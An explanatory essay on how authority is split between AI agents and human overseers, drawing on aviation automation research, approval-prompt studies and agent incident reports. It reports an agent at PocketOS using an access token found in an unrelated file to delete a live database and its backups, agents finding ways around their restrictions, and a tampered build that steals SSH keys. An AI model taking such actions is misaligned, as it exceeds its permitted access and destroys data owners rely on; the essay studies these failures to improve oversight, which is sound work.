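# Dividing authority between AI agents and human overseers

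## What does it mean to divide authority between an agent and its overseer?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands on a server, editing files, sending messages or buying things, and it chooses most of the steps itself. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which steps it may take alone and which must wait for a person. There are two basic arrangements. Under management by consent, the agent may not act until a person explicitly approves. Under management by exception, the agent acts on its own, and a person may override it. Engineers developed both arrangements for aircraft and other automated machinery long before AI agents existed, and researchers have studied how well people perform in each for about five decades.

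In either arrangement, the overseer is the person who supervises the agent and can approve, refuse, stop or correct what it does. The agent and the overseer divide authority between them.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

Authority is the power to decide whether an action happens. Ability is the means and skill to carry it out, and responsibility is having to answer for the result. People confuse the three because in ordinary work one person usually has all of them. In a cockpit, they can be divided between two people. The co-pilot may fly the whole approach and have all the skill needed to land, but the captain can take back the controls at any moment and will usually have to answer for a bad landing even if the co-pilot flew it.

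On a computer, the difference between what an agent can do and what it is authorized to do is easy to overlook. An agent that runs under an administrator's account can delete any file on the machine. An instruction to ask before deleting removes its authority to delete files on its own but not its ability to do so, so the division holds only as long as the agent follows the instruction. Removing the account's delete permission takes away both the authority and the ability.

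A person can also be responsible for a decision without having the authority or ability to make it. Billings (1991) explains in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* that American regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority because that pilot bears the final responsibility for the safety of the flight. Some aircraft, however, have flight computers with hard limits on how steeply the pilot can bank or pitch. Billings observes that these limits put the designers in ultimate command, while the pilot remains as responsible as before. An overseer of software can have a related problem, with full authority to approve an action but no real ability to judge it. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that passing a decision up to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context,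 time or expertise to make it.

Authority differs from autonomy as well. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, describes autonomous automation as the kind that performs many operations after a single input at the start. An agent can work for six hours without a word from anyone and still have no authority to delete one file. (The same study uses "authority" more narrowly than this, for machine functions that the operator cannot override.)

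### Sheridan's ten levels

In supervisory control, a person directs and monitors a machine that does the task itself. The idea took shape in the 1970s, largely through Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of its early settings was the sea floor. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms when a computer does part of the work.

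Sheridan also listed ten ways to split a decision between a person and a computer, and researchers still treat the list as the standard scale. The table paraphrases the 1987 version, which the National Research Council reprints.

| Level | What the machine does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts without help |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
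| 3 | Cuts the list down to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Takes the advice or leaves it, then acts |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out once the person approves | Must say yes (**consent**) |
| 6 | Announces an action and carries it out when a set time runs out | Can say no within that time (**veto window**) |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards | Learns what happened (**action, then report**) |
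| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request | Has to think of asking |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if the machine selects the event for reporting | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Has no part in it |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important one in the table, because an overseer who does nothing stops the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. Level 6 gives the overseer a veto window, a fixed time in which a person can stop an announced action. This only works if the person notices the announcement.

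The National Research Council explains that at level 7 the operator receives a report but cannot influence the decision, and that the report is useful mainly because the action may affect something else the operator looks after.

The best level depends on the task. The council suggests that most people would be happy with an alarm clock or a washing machine at level 7 or above, but would want a babysitting robot at level 2 or 1, if they wanted one at all. A single number also can't describe a whole job, since a machine may be free to gather information but not to act on it. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999), a study of air traffic control, makes a stronger criticism: the scale lists possible degrees of intervention but doesn't explain how a supervisor should decide when to intervene or when to move from one level to another. This criticism seems right, because the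 scale is useful for describing an arrangement but offers little help in choosing one.

### What Billings meant by consent and exception

People often quote the two management terms without their original wording, which is milder than the way the terms were later used. Billings defines management by consent as automation that works towards its given goals by itself but needs consent before it starts "successive phases of flight, or certain critical procedures". The pilot approves these major steps, but not the thousands of small adjustments the machine makes between them. Billings's example is the Airbus A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action. He knew of no earlier aircraft that worked this way.

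An AI agent that stops for approval before every command is therefore under much stricter control than Billings described, although both arrangements count as management by consent. How often the agent stops is a separate setting, and it may differ by a factor of a hundred between two products advertised as having "human approval."

Billings liked the consent approach because pilots stay involved, know what the system is about to do, and have a chance to object. But he wrote that their consent has to be informed, and that more research was needed on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

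In the same report, management by exception means that the automation can perform all the actions the mission requires and "performs them unless the pilot takes exception". The flight management computers of 1991 already worked this way and could fly an entire programmed route. Pilots stepped in fairly often, but usually because air traffic control had changed the route, most commonly during the descent. A pilot could therefore get plenty of practice at changing the computer's instructions but very little at catching its mistakes. Billings worried about long stretches with nothing to do, when even a capable and motivated pilot gets tired or starts thinking about problems at home.

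He calls full automation "autonomous operation". The system follows instructions its designers built in, and the pilots don't need to monitor or manage it. The A320's flight limits work this way, as do the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 computers that reconfigure the aircraft's subsystems after certain equipment failures.

Billings's categories and Sheridan's levels overlap but do not match exactly. Consent is level 5, and full automation is level 10 or close to it. Exception has no level of its own. One form of it is a veto window, which lets the overseer object before the action. Another is action followed by a report, provided the overseer can still halt or undo the action. Billings stretches the word "consent" somewhat when he remarks that a stabilising device running throughout the flight could count as working by consent because the pilots can turn it off. On the definitions used here, the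 power to switch something off is a power to override and belongs under exception.

### Where the exception principle came from

The idea began in factory offices. In 1886 Henry Towne, co-owner of the lock-making firm Yale & Towne, complained to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that hardly anyone had organised the management of factories or written about it. Dekker and Woods count him among the first to discuss management by exception, at least in part, as a way to supervise.

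The name comes from the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor's *Shop Management* (1903, republished as a book in 1911). Taylor describes a manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", who believes that he must initial each one and that doing so keeps him in touch with the business. This is management by consent in its worst form, though Taylor does not use the term. Under the exception principle, an assistant first compares the reports with past averages and marks the especially good and especially bad results. The manager then gets the whole picture in a few minutes and can spend the rest of the day on broader policy and on studying "the character and fitness of the important men under him".

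In the mid-1970s, Dekker and Woods write, researchers on supervisory control applied Taylor's principle to machines. A computer now did the assistant's work of sifting the data and flagging what mattered. The principle may not suit machines as well as it suited Taylor's manager, who read about work that his men had already done and could let a bad week in one department wait until he had finished reading. A pilot or a server administrator may have only a minute to respond. Taylor also assumed that the manager would use the time he saved to find out whom he could trust with what, but a computer that flags problems does nothing to make that happen.

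The word "exception" is ambiguous too. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, in which the process itself departs from what people expect, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is in charge of the process is not coping or soon will not be. A computer can often detect an anomaly by comparing a measurement with a threshold. Judging how well somebody else is handling the anomaly is much harder to automate.

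### A full disk and some old backups

Suppose a company's server has 40 gigabytes of disk space left and is using 10 an hour, so the customer database will stop in four hours. An administrator asks an AI agent to free some space. The agent finds 600 gigabytes of backups that are more than a year old and proposes to delete them. Nearly all are copies of data that exist elsewhere, but one may be the only remaining copy of the records from a billing system that the company has since shut down, and its file name doesn't show this.

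Under consent, the agent shows the administrator the command and waits. If she approves, the agent deletes the files. If she is in a meeting, the files stay and the disk keeps filling. In Billings's looser version, the agent would have searched the disk without asking and stopped for approval only before the deletion. In the strict version, it would already have asked a dozen times for permission to list the contents of folders.

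Under a veto window of fifteen minutes, the agent announces that it will delete the backups at 2:15 unless someone objects. An administrator who reads the message at 2:05 can still allow or block the deletion, as before, but she has less time to look into it. If she reads it at 2:30, it is too late to object.

Under management by exception without a window to object beforehand, the agent starts deleting files at once and keeps a log that the overseer can watch. She may interrupt it halfway, but this saves the billing records only if the agent hasn't deleted them yet or the server keeps deleted files for a while before erasing them.

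Under full automation, the company has set the agent to keep disk usage below a certain level, and the agent deletes files without telling anyone. The administrator learns that the billing records were deleted only when an auditor asks for them.

Any of these arrangements can let a harmful action through or block a good one. The agent might delete the only copy of the billing records, or the overseer might refuse the deletion out of caution when every file has a duplicate, and the database would stop unnecessarily. Delay can also do harm, even when the overseer decides correctly. If an administrator studies the list and correctly approves it after five hours, the database will already have been down for an hour.

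Consent and a veto window give the same result if the administrator is at her desk, pays attention and knows what the files are. They give different results when she is away, busy or mistaken. If she is away, consent blocks or delays the agent's actions, while a veto window or management by exception lets them all through, good and bad. The choice therefore depends partly on which error is expected to do less harm. Here delay is less harmful, because a stopped database can be restarted, whereas lost billing records can't be recovered. Aircraft designers have applied the same reasoning. Billings reports that Douglas, the maker of the MD-11, avoided fully automating any task that irreversibly affected the aircraft's ability to complete its mission.

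Mirsky and colleagues describe the same tension in a personal assistant that manages someone's calendar. The assistant is useless if it asks for confirmation too often, but it violates the user's expectations if it acts too independently. It may be fine for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. They add that in the long workflows agents now handle, users often specify the result they want far more explicitly than the division of authority. The administrator, for example, asked for disk space but did not indicate who should decide about the backups.

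### What changes when the agent is learned

The machines in Billings's report did what engineers had specified. A learned agent is a system that acts in the world and whose behaviour comes from training, so no specification lists its limits and people must find them by testing. A pilot can read in the A320 manual which limits the flight computers will hold. Nobody, including the developer, knows which kinds of backup the administrator's agent will misjudge, so no manual could list them.

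The contrast is easy to exaggerate. A specification is little use to an operator who doesn't understand it. Billings discusses the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore, in which one of the autopilot's descent modes may have played a part. The cockpit display showed the mode in text, and he attributes such problems to poor understanding of complicated, interacting systems. Still, pilots could learn how the A320 behaved, and airlines could write procedures around that behaviour once they saw the danger.

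A learned agent's success on one task is also weaker evidence about the next than a person's would be. A technician who can tell a disposable backup from a vital one on Monday's server can generally do so on Tuesday's. Language models, the learned systems behind most current agents, are less consistent. Mirsky and colleagues report that these models succeed on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions, but that their performance still depends on how the task is worded. Those tests are very different from file management, so the finding is only suggestive. If the same inconsistency holds for server work, an agent that has cleared old log files fifty times without error has given little evidence of how it will handle backups, even though the two jobs look nearly the same to the person watching.

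A supplier can also replace the model behind an agent overnight without changing the agent's name or interface. When ordinary software is updated, its makers can usually list the functions they altered, but further training can change a model's behaviour in areas that nobody meant to change. An administrator who has spent three months learning that an agent is careful with backups therefore can't assume that it will still be careful after the model is replaced.

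Billings required that any automation a person has to monitor be predictable. The pilot notices a failure by comparing what the machine does with an internal model of how it normally behaves, and can't do this without a sound model. Billings expected the problem to grow with "smart" systems, which help to make decisions or make them outright. He thought they would need a long period of close monitoring, and he suggested mandatory consent as one way to provide it. But the person giving consent relies on the same internal model. The administrator decides whether to check the backup folder or just approve the deletion based on where she believes the agent's error boundary is, the line between the situations it handles correctly and those in which it fails.

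## When does approval before each action prevent harm?

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter asked 206 airline pilots to compare management by consent, in which automation acts only after the pilot approves, with management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their experience gave them some grounds for wanting it, since 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point, and a substantial number had found it too difficult to override, too easy to override, or both.

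Pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, when workload was high and when the task wasn't critical. The shift is easy to defend for uncritical tasks, because mistakes in them do little damage. It is harder to defend when pilots are rushed or busy, because they have as little attention to spare for catching the machine's mistakes after it has acted as for giving consent beforehand. The survey also measured only what pilots wanted, not whether they could judge the actions they approved.

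### What thirty pilots failed to notice

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether 30 Boeing 757 pilots would notice conflicts during simulated descents. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions on where an aircraft may go and at what height. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the clearance was unsuitable or the flight computers were about to carry it out incorrectly. A pilot who noticed could refuse the action or step in.

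Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, call these problems goal conflicts and implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the clearance breaks a regulation or some other restriction on the flight, or is impossible to follow (for example, an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft). In an implementation conflict, the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or does the job in a way the pilot doesn't want.

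The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, attributes missed extra actions by the automation to the way pilots monitor a highly automated aircraft. They look at particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, and no longer scan all the instruments. If the automation does too little, this check has a good chance of catching it, because the expected change is missing. If the automation does what the pilot expects and something else besides, the check succeeds, and the pilot has no reason to look where the extra action shows up.

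Olson gives the example of some flight computers that delete every altitude restriction stored for the descent when the pilot selects a different landing runway. The designers did this because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions wrong. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a neighboring parallel runway, he still expects it to follow the old restrictions. The pilot gets the runway he asked for but often doesn't check the restrictions, and the aircraft then misses an altitude the controller assigned.

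The administrator with the full disk could make the same mistake. Suppose she approves a clean-up script after checking that it deletes the old backups, but the script also removes the schedule for making new ones. She has checked only the part she asked for, and unlike the pilots, she has no manual in which she could have read about the rest.

Olson reports that nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the flight computer page containing the information they needed to detect an error still missed the error. The page was crowded with numbers that looked alike.

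Loading clearances automatically also made things worse. The experiment involved data link, which sends clearances to the cockpit as digital messages instead of by voice, and one version of the system loaded them directly into the flight computers. Pilots who used that version knew less about the current state of their aircraft. They were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them, and when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they responded late or in the wrong way. Some tried to diagnose the autopilot because they thought it was faulty. Entering the altitude by hand had presumably forced pilots to think about it. An interface that reduces consent to one button saves effort, but it may also remove some of the thinking that served as a check.

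Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the dissertation behind these results, adds that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. Pilots who trust the controllers have less reason to question a clearance, but the effect of distrusting the automation is odd, because distrust should make people look harder. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the system had used it less and so had a poorer idea of what it would do, but this is a guess. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft type were less likely to notice the data-link system misbehaving than those with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience in service to compensate. That result is tentative because the experiment included so few pilots.

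### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test of consent, this time with software. Anthropic develops the Claude language models and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Under manual review, Claude Code shows a permission prompt with the command it proposes and waits for the user to approve or refuse. In auto mode, a classifier, a separate automated check, examines each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous.

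Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment it had set up. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but they knew only that it was a coding study, not that it was about approvals.

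The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a hit rate (the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops) of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands the two disagreed on, so the rest of this table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
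| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only about 5% of those that it allowed. Six refusals are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they provide no evidence that tired human reviewers are good at catching what a classifier misses.

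The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many mostly harmless actions. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless Anthropic randomly assigned the position of the dangerous prompt, part of the drop could come from having more fast clickers in the later group.

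Even so, fatigue explains only a minor part of the failure. Testers who were still fresh let through about 83% of the dangerous commands, so even if every session had been short, testers would have caught only about 17%, too few for a safety check.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was assessing its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping. The vendor's role in recording the approvals helps somewhat, but the article doesn't explain who chose the dangerous commands, and a classifier will do better on kinds of danger its makers anticipated. The article also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked in this study, which matters because a useless classifier that blocked every command would have a hit rate of 100%.

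The testers' situation matters more for what the study implies about consent, because they weren't working in their own code. If one of them approved a command that deleted a database, no colleague would lose work, and a tester might reasonably have guessed that a study environment held nothing of value. Developers do seem to relax in such settings. In a survey of people who use coding agents, 82.2% were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*). On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful.

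So 13.6% probably underestimates how often a developer would stop a dangerous command on her own company's server. But she would have to stop these commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the classifier, and owning the code seems unlikely to produce that much improvement. The finding that most people approve a plainly dangerous command when it arrives among routine ones seems fairly secure. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. That recommendation is consistent with the study if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system well, although the study didn't test those conditions.

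### Why a low refusal rate proves little

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, which describe how the agent intends to carry out a whole task. Anthropic takes the low rejection rate for prompts as a sign that many users approve them without reading, and the higher rate for plans as a sign that users examine those more closely.

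The first inference doesn't follow from the approval rate alone. If two prompts in every thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them all. A reviewer who refused 3% at random would seem fifteen times as strict but would miss nearly all the harmful ones. Judging a reviewer requires knowing which prompts were harmful, and ordinary usage records don't include this. The experiment with planted commands, despite its faults, is therefore more informative than the 97% approval rate.

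The plan figure is also ambiguous. Rejecting a plan often means asking for a different approach, which is easy for the user before work has started. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another library or because the agent misunderstood her, reasons that have little to do with danger. The data also include no test of whether users would find a harmful step deliberately inserted into a plan.

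Still, the gap between 3% and 39% is wide enough to suggest that the same people behave differently depending on what they are judging. A plan is in ordinary language, covers the entire task, and arrives while the user still remembers what she asked for, so she can compare it with her request. A single shell command in the middle of the work gives her much less to compare. Approving plans is also much closer to the looser kind of consent that Billings described.

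Many users respond to constant prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Asking for approval very often can therefore lead to actions running without any approval. A designer may choose level 5 on Sheridan's scale for a product, but its users may move to level 7 or beyond.

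### What developers look at

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. All of these figures are self-reported, and the researchers think the last one is probably too low. One interviewee disliked reading every request because "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

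Few developers in the survey treat all requests alike. 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of requests they didn't expect. They were also less willing to approve an action that didn't fit the task. 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never let it act as the root user, which has full control of the system.

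Scrutinising only the requests that look risky is a sensible use of limited attention, and in principle it could make consent work well even for someone who ignores most prompts. A developer who approves a hundred file listings without scrutiny and stops at the one deletion has lost nothing. However, this works only if dangerous requests look dangerous and the developer knows enough about the agent to recognise an unexpected one. In the survey, 73% of respondents believed that they fully understood their agent's behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent when they discussed it at length. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they expected.

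Developers who review an agent's code carefully also don't always review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about both the code that agents write and the actions they take while writing it. Among the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. That figure would include someone who studied every request except one harmless kind. But the distinction between code and actions is important, because even a perfect code review would miss a command that deleted data or exposed a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

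Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users of agents probably hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, so the result doesn't show that warnings make people careless. It does suggest that knowing about the danger in general isn't enough to make someone examine a particular request.

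### Harmful commands that look routine

The damage agents have done to people's files shows why so many requests are hard to judge. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 described a demonstrated method of attack, and the rest described a weakness not yet shown to cause harm. The harm included overwritten source code, erased home directories and leaked passwords. In 42% of the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

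A routine build command, which turns source code into a working program, can hide an attack from the person who approves it. In one example, a developer's project uses outside code that an attacker has tampered with. When the build runs, a hidden script reads her SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other machines, and changes her command line settings. The permission prompt shows the same build command she has approved every day for a year. Reading it more slowly wouldn't help, because the text contains no sign of what will happen.

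In other cases, the harm depends on a small detail of the command. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but on many systems the tilde also stands for the user's home directory. The agent hadn't marked it as a literal character, so the command deleted the home directory. Even a careful reader could miss that mistake. There are also many ways to write the same deletion, so a developer who stops to check every use of the standard delete command may not notice a short Python program that removes the same files.

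These are versions of the pilots' problem with the runway. The command does what the developer expects, such as building the program, but it also does something extra that causes the harm. A pilot could in principle have found the missing altitude restrictions on another page, but the permission prompt for the poisoned build has no other page where the developer could find the extra action.

Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved losses that could not be reversed, and another 29% involved losses that took substantial effort to repair. Of the users whose awareness Zhong and colleagues could determine, 83% noticed the harm at once, though that figure is surely inflated because people seldom report losses they never notice. So people could recognise the damage when they saw it, but they could not see it before they approved the action.

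Public reports are good evidence of the kinds of harm a reviewer has to recognise, but they can't establish how often approval fails to prevent harm. People report it when an agent erases a drive, but not when they refuse a prompt and carry on working. In some reported cases, nobody approved the action because the agent ran with its approval prompts switched off or found a way around its restrictions.

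### What informed consent needs

Billings wanted the pilot's consent to be informed. To give informed consent, an overseer needs to see what the action will change, have time to look at it, and have some expectation of her own to judge the proposal against. She also needs to receive few enough requests that she can give each one some thought.

Fewer requests should ease approval fatigue, but letting users write rules in advance may not reduce the number of requests. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some participants set policies about the consequences they would allow, while others approved each action or left the review to a model. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act,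 and a person then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Reducing requests helps only if someone has decided which actions don't need approval. Past approvals are a bad guide to that decision, and Salerno and colleagues warn that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

Showing users the consequences of commands probably helps more, given how many dangerous commands the fresh testers approved. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It lists what each command altered, so the user can approve the result instead of guessing it from the command. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could see this list detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent thought the changes fit the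 goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, 99% of the time, and interrupted the user less. These are the designers' own tests, and they don't measure whether a person would have spotted the three remaining problems. Holding changes back can't undo the theft of a password, so the user still has to decide beforehand whether to allow access to secrets.

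A reviewer's first check matters less when a change can be reversed. Developers appear to understand this. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, developers asked for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of the answers.

A software command can wait for approval more easily than an aircraft in descent can, but the user is often in a hurry because the agent does nothing useful until she answers. Olson cites a review of research which found that people deciding under time pressure use less of the available information or use it more superficially, and tend to lock in on one strategy. Consent therefore works best where a delay does little harm. The administrator has four hours before her database stops, so she can spend ten minutes on a list of backups. If her server were under attack, she might not have even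 one minute.

The overseer's expectation is the hardest of these to supply. It helps her notice when a proposal doesn't fit the task, but the pilots' experience shows that it can also direct her attention to the wrong place. A better request would therefore highlight the unexpected part. If the flight computer had announced that the new runway would erase four altitude restrictions, the pilot wouldn't have needed to remember that this could happen. Similarly, an agent could list changes that go beyond the user's instruction separately from those she asked for. This won't always work, because the agent may be wrong about what a command does or what the user meant.

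Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. Airlines often require one pilot to confirm the other's entries in the flight computer, but Olson notes that this catches relatively few errors because both pilots understand the situation and the automation in much the same way. Two administrators who both believe the agent handles old backups reliably would probably approve the same deletion. A colleague who remembers the old billing system would be a better second reviewer.

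## When can an overseer who intervenes only on exceptions act in time?

Under management by exception the agent doesn't wait, so the overseer has to catch a harmful action while she can still stop or undo it. She must notice that something is happening, understand that it is harmful, and intervene. If all the times run from the moment the action starts, she succeeds only when:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to intervene < time until the harm is irreversible*

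The left side depends mostly on the overseer and her tools, and the right side on the action and the system it changes. Engineers can often lengthen the time on the right side, for example by adding a veto window before the action starts. All of these times vary from case to case. The cases that are hardest to understand take the longest and may also do the most damage, so an overseer who is fast enough on average may still be too slow for those cases.

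### Deleting the backups with and without a way back

Suppose the administrator with the full disk lets the agent delete old backups on its own, and it reaches the old billing records two minutes after it starts. She is watching the log and sees after 30 seconds that the agent is deleting archives, but she needs 20 minutes to find out whether another copy of the billing records exists. If the server erases files immediately, she can save the records only by stopping the agent before she investigates.

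If the server keeps deleted files for 48 hours, she no longer has to watch the log constantly, as long as she reads it while the files can still be restored.

| What the administrator does | Notice | Understand | Intervene | Time available | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the log and checks before stopping the agent (no recovery) | 30 seconds | 20 minutes | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | No |
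| Watches the log and stops the agent before checking (no recovery) | 30 seconds | Afterwards | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Reads the log at nine the next morning (48-hour recovery) | 19 hours | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 48 hours | Yes |
| Reads the log on Monday after a Friday deletion (48-hour recovery) | 67 hours | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 48 hours | No |

Stopping the agent first works here because a pause does little harm and the agent can resume. But the administrator has to be suspicious of a deletion she more or less asked for. She can be much less alert if there is a recovery period, though it needs to be longer than 48 hours if the company reads its logs only on weekdays.

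In this example, though, deleted files that the server keeps still take up space, and the database will stop in four hours unless space is freed. The agent would have to move the backups to other storage instead. At 100 megabytes per second, moving all 600 gigabytes would take 100 minutes, so there is enough time.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives his account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which were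 on the same volume.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person, but the deletion had finished long before. Thirty hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, though it eventually recovered it.

Railway explains that customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo it. When a program sent the same request directly to Railway's servers, the deletion was immediate and could not be undone. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The delay probably protects the next customer better than closer monitoring would, because nobody can read, understand and stop a command in nine seconds. Crane says he did not know that the token could delete volumes, so he had not chosen to supervise deletions by exception.

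A log does little good if the overseer reads it after the last chance to act. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) make this argument in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, which examines what 63 public papers and documents about agents disclose. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agent's actions, but only six made clear where a person or policy could stop the agent, and only two how to recover from a wrong action. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail, and a product may have a recovery feature that its documents don't describe, so the counts don't show how often products lack such features. They do suggest that developers write much more about recording actions than about stopping or reversing them.

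### An aircraft with no radio

Understanding is often the slowest of the three steps, and Dekker and Woods studied it in air traffic control. In the 1990s, aviation planners were considering "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would manage only exceptions instead of directing every aircraft. No such system existed yet, so Dekker and Woods invented incidents that could happen under free flight and asked practitioners to resolve them.

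In the incident they report most fully, the participants were four working controllers with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, a flight dispatcher and a pilot. The group studied mock handbook pages containing the future rules, then gathered around a picture of a radar screen showing two streams of traffic that were going to cross. One aircraft began transmitting the code for a radio failure. Its crew had just reported starting to climb, and its altitude reports had now stopped too. The crew might continue to their home base, the planned destination, for repairs or land somewhere nearer.

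The radio failure was an anomaly in Dekker and Woods's sense. Whether it was also an exception depended on how well the other crews would handle it, and the group couldn't tell. The last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one participant pointed out that the aircraft could be at 37,000. They also disagreed about where it would go. There is a procedure for radio failures, but the participants knew pilots don't always follow it.

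They then discussed interventions, starting with the strongest, and found a problem with each. One controller wanted to take direct control of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart, but another thought this would be "a mad scramble". Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre would flood a busy controller with messages. Taking over only the leading aircraft would leave those behind free to choose their own paths, which might make a collision more likely. A general warning would contain little useful information, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do.

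Finally one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another suggested that the incoming pilots would have a better view of the aircraft on their own collision avoidance displays. That offered little reassurance, because the failure meant the silent aircraft's collision avoidance equipment might not have been working.

Dekker and Woods conclude that the controllers faced three linked choices: when to intervene, how many aircraft to take over, and how much authority to take from each. A controller who intervenes early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so he has to restrict many of them, which is hard to justify to pilots and airlines when the danger may never develop. If he waits, he has better evidence but time to reach only a few aircraft. Late intervention is also hard to carry out because those few need detailed instructions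 while others around them still fly as they like.

Experience might not teach a controller when to intervene. Based on conversations with practitioners, Dekker and Woods expect a controller who has intervened late to think "that was close" and step in sooner next time. But intervening early removes the evidence of whether it was necessary, so the controller may gradually return to waiting.

### What a discussion among six people can show

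Because the study had no hard time limit and the radar picture didn't move, it can't show how long a controller would need or how often he would be too late. Dekker and Woods also encouraged participants to consider as many developments and solutions as possible. That makes it less surprising that the participants didn't agree on a solution, whereas a single controller on duty would have had to choose one.

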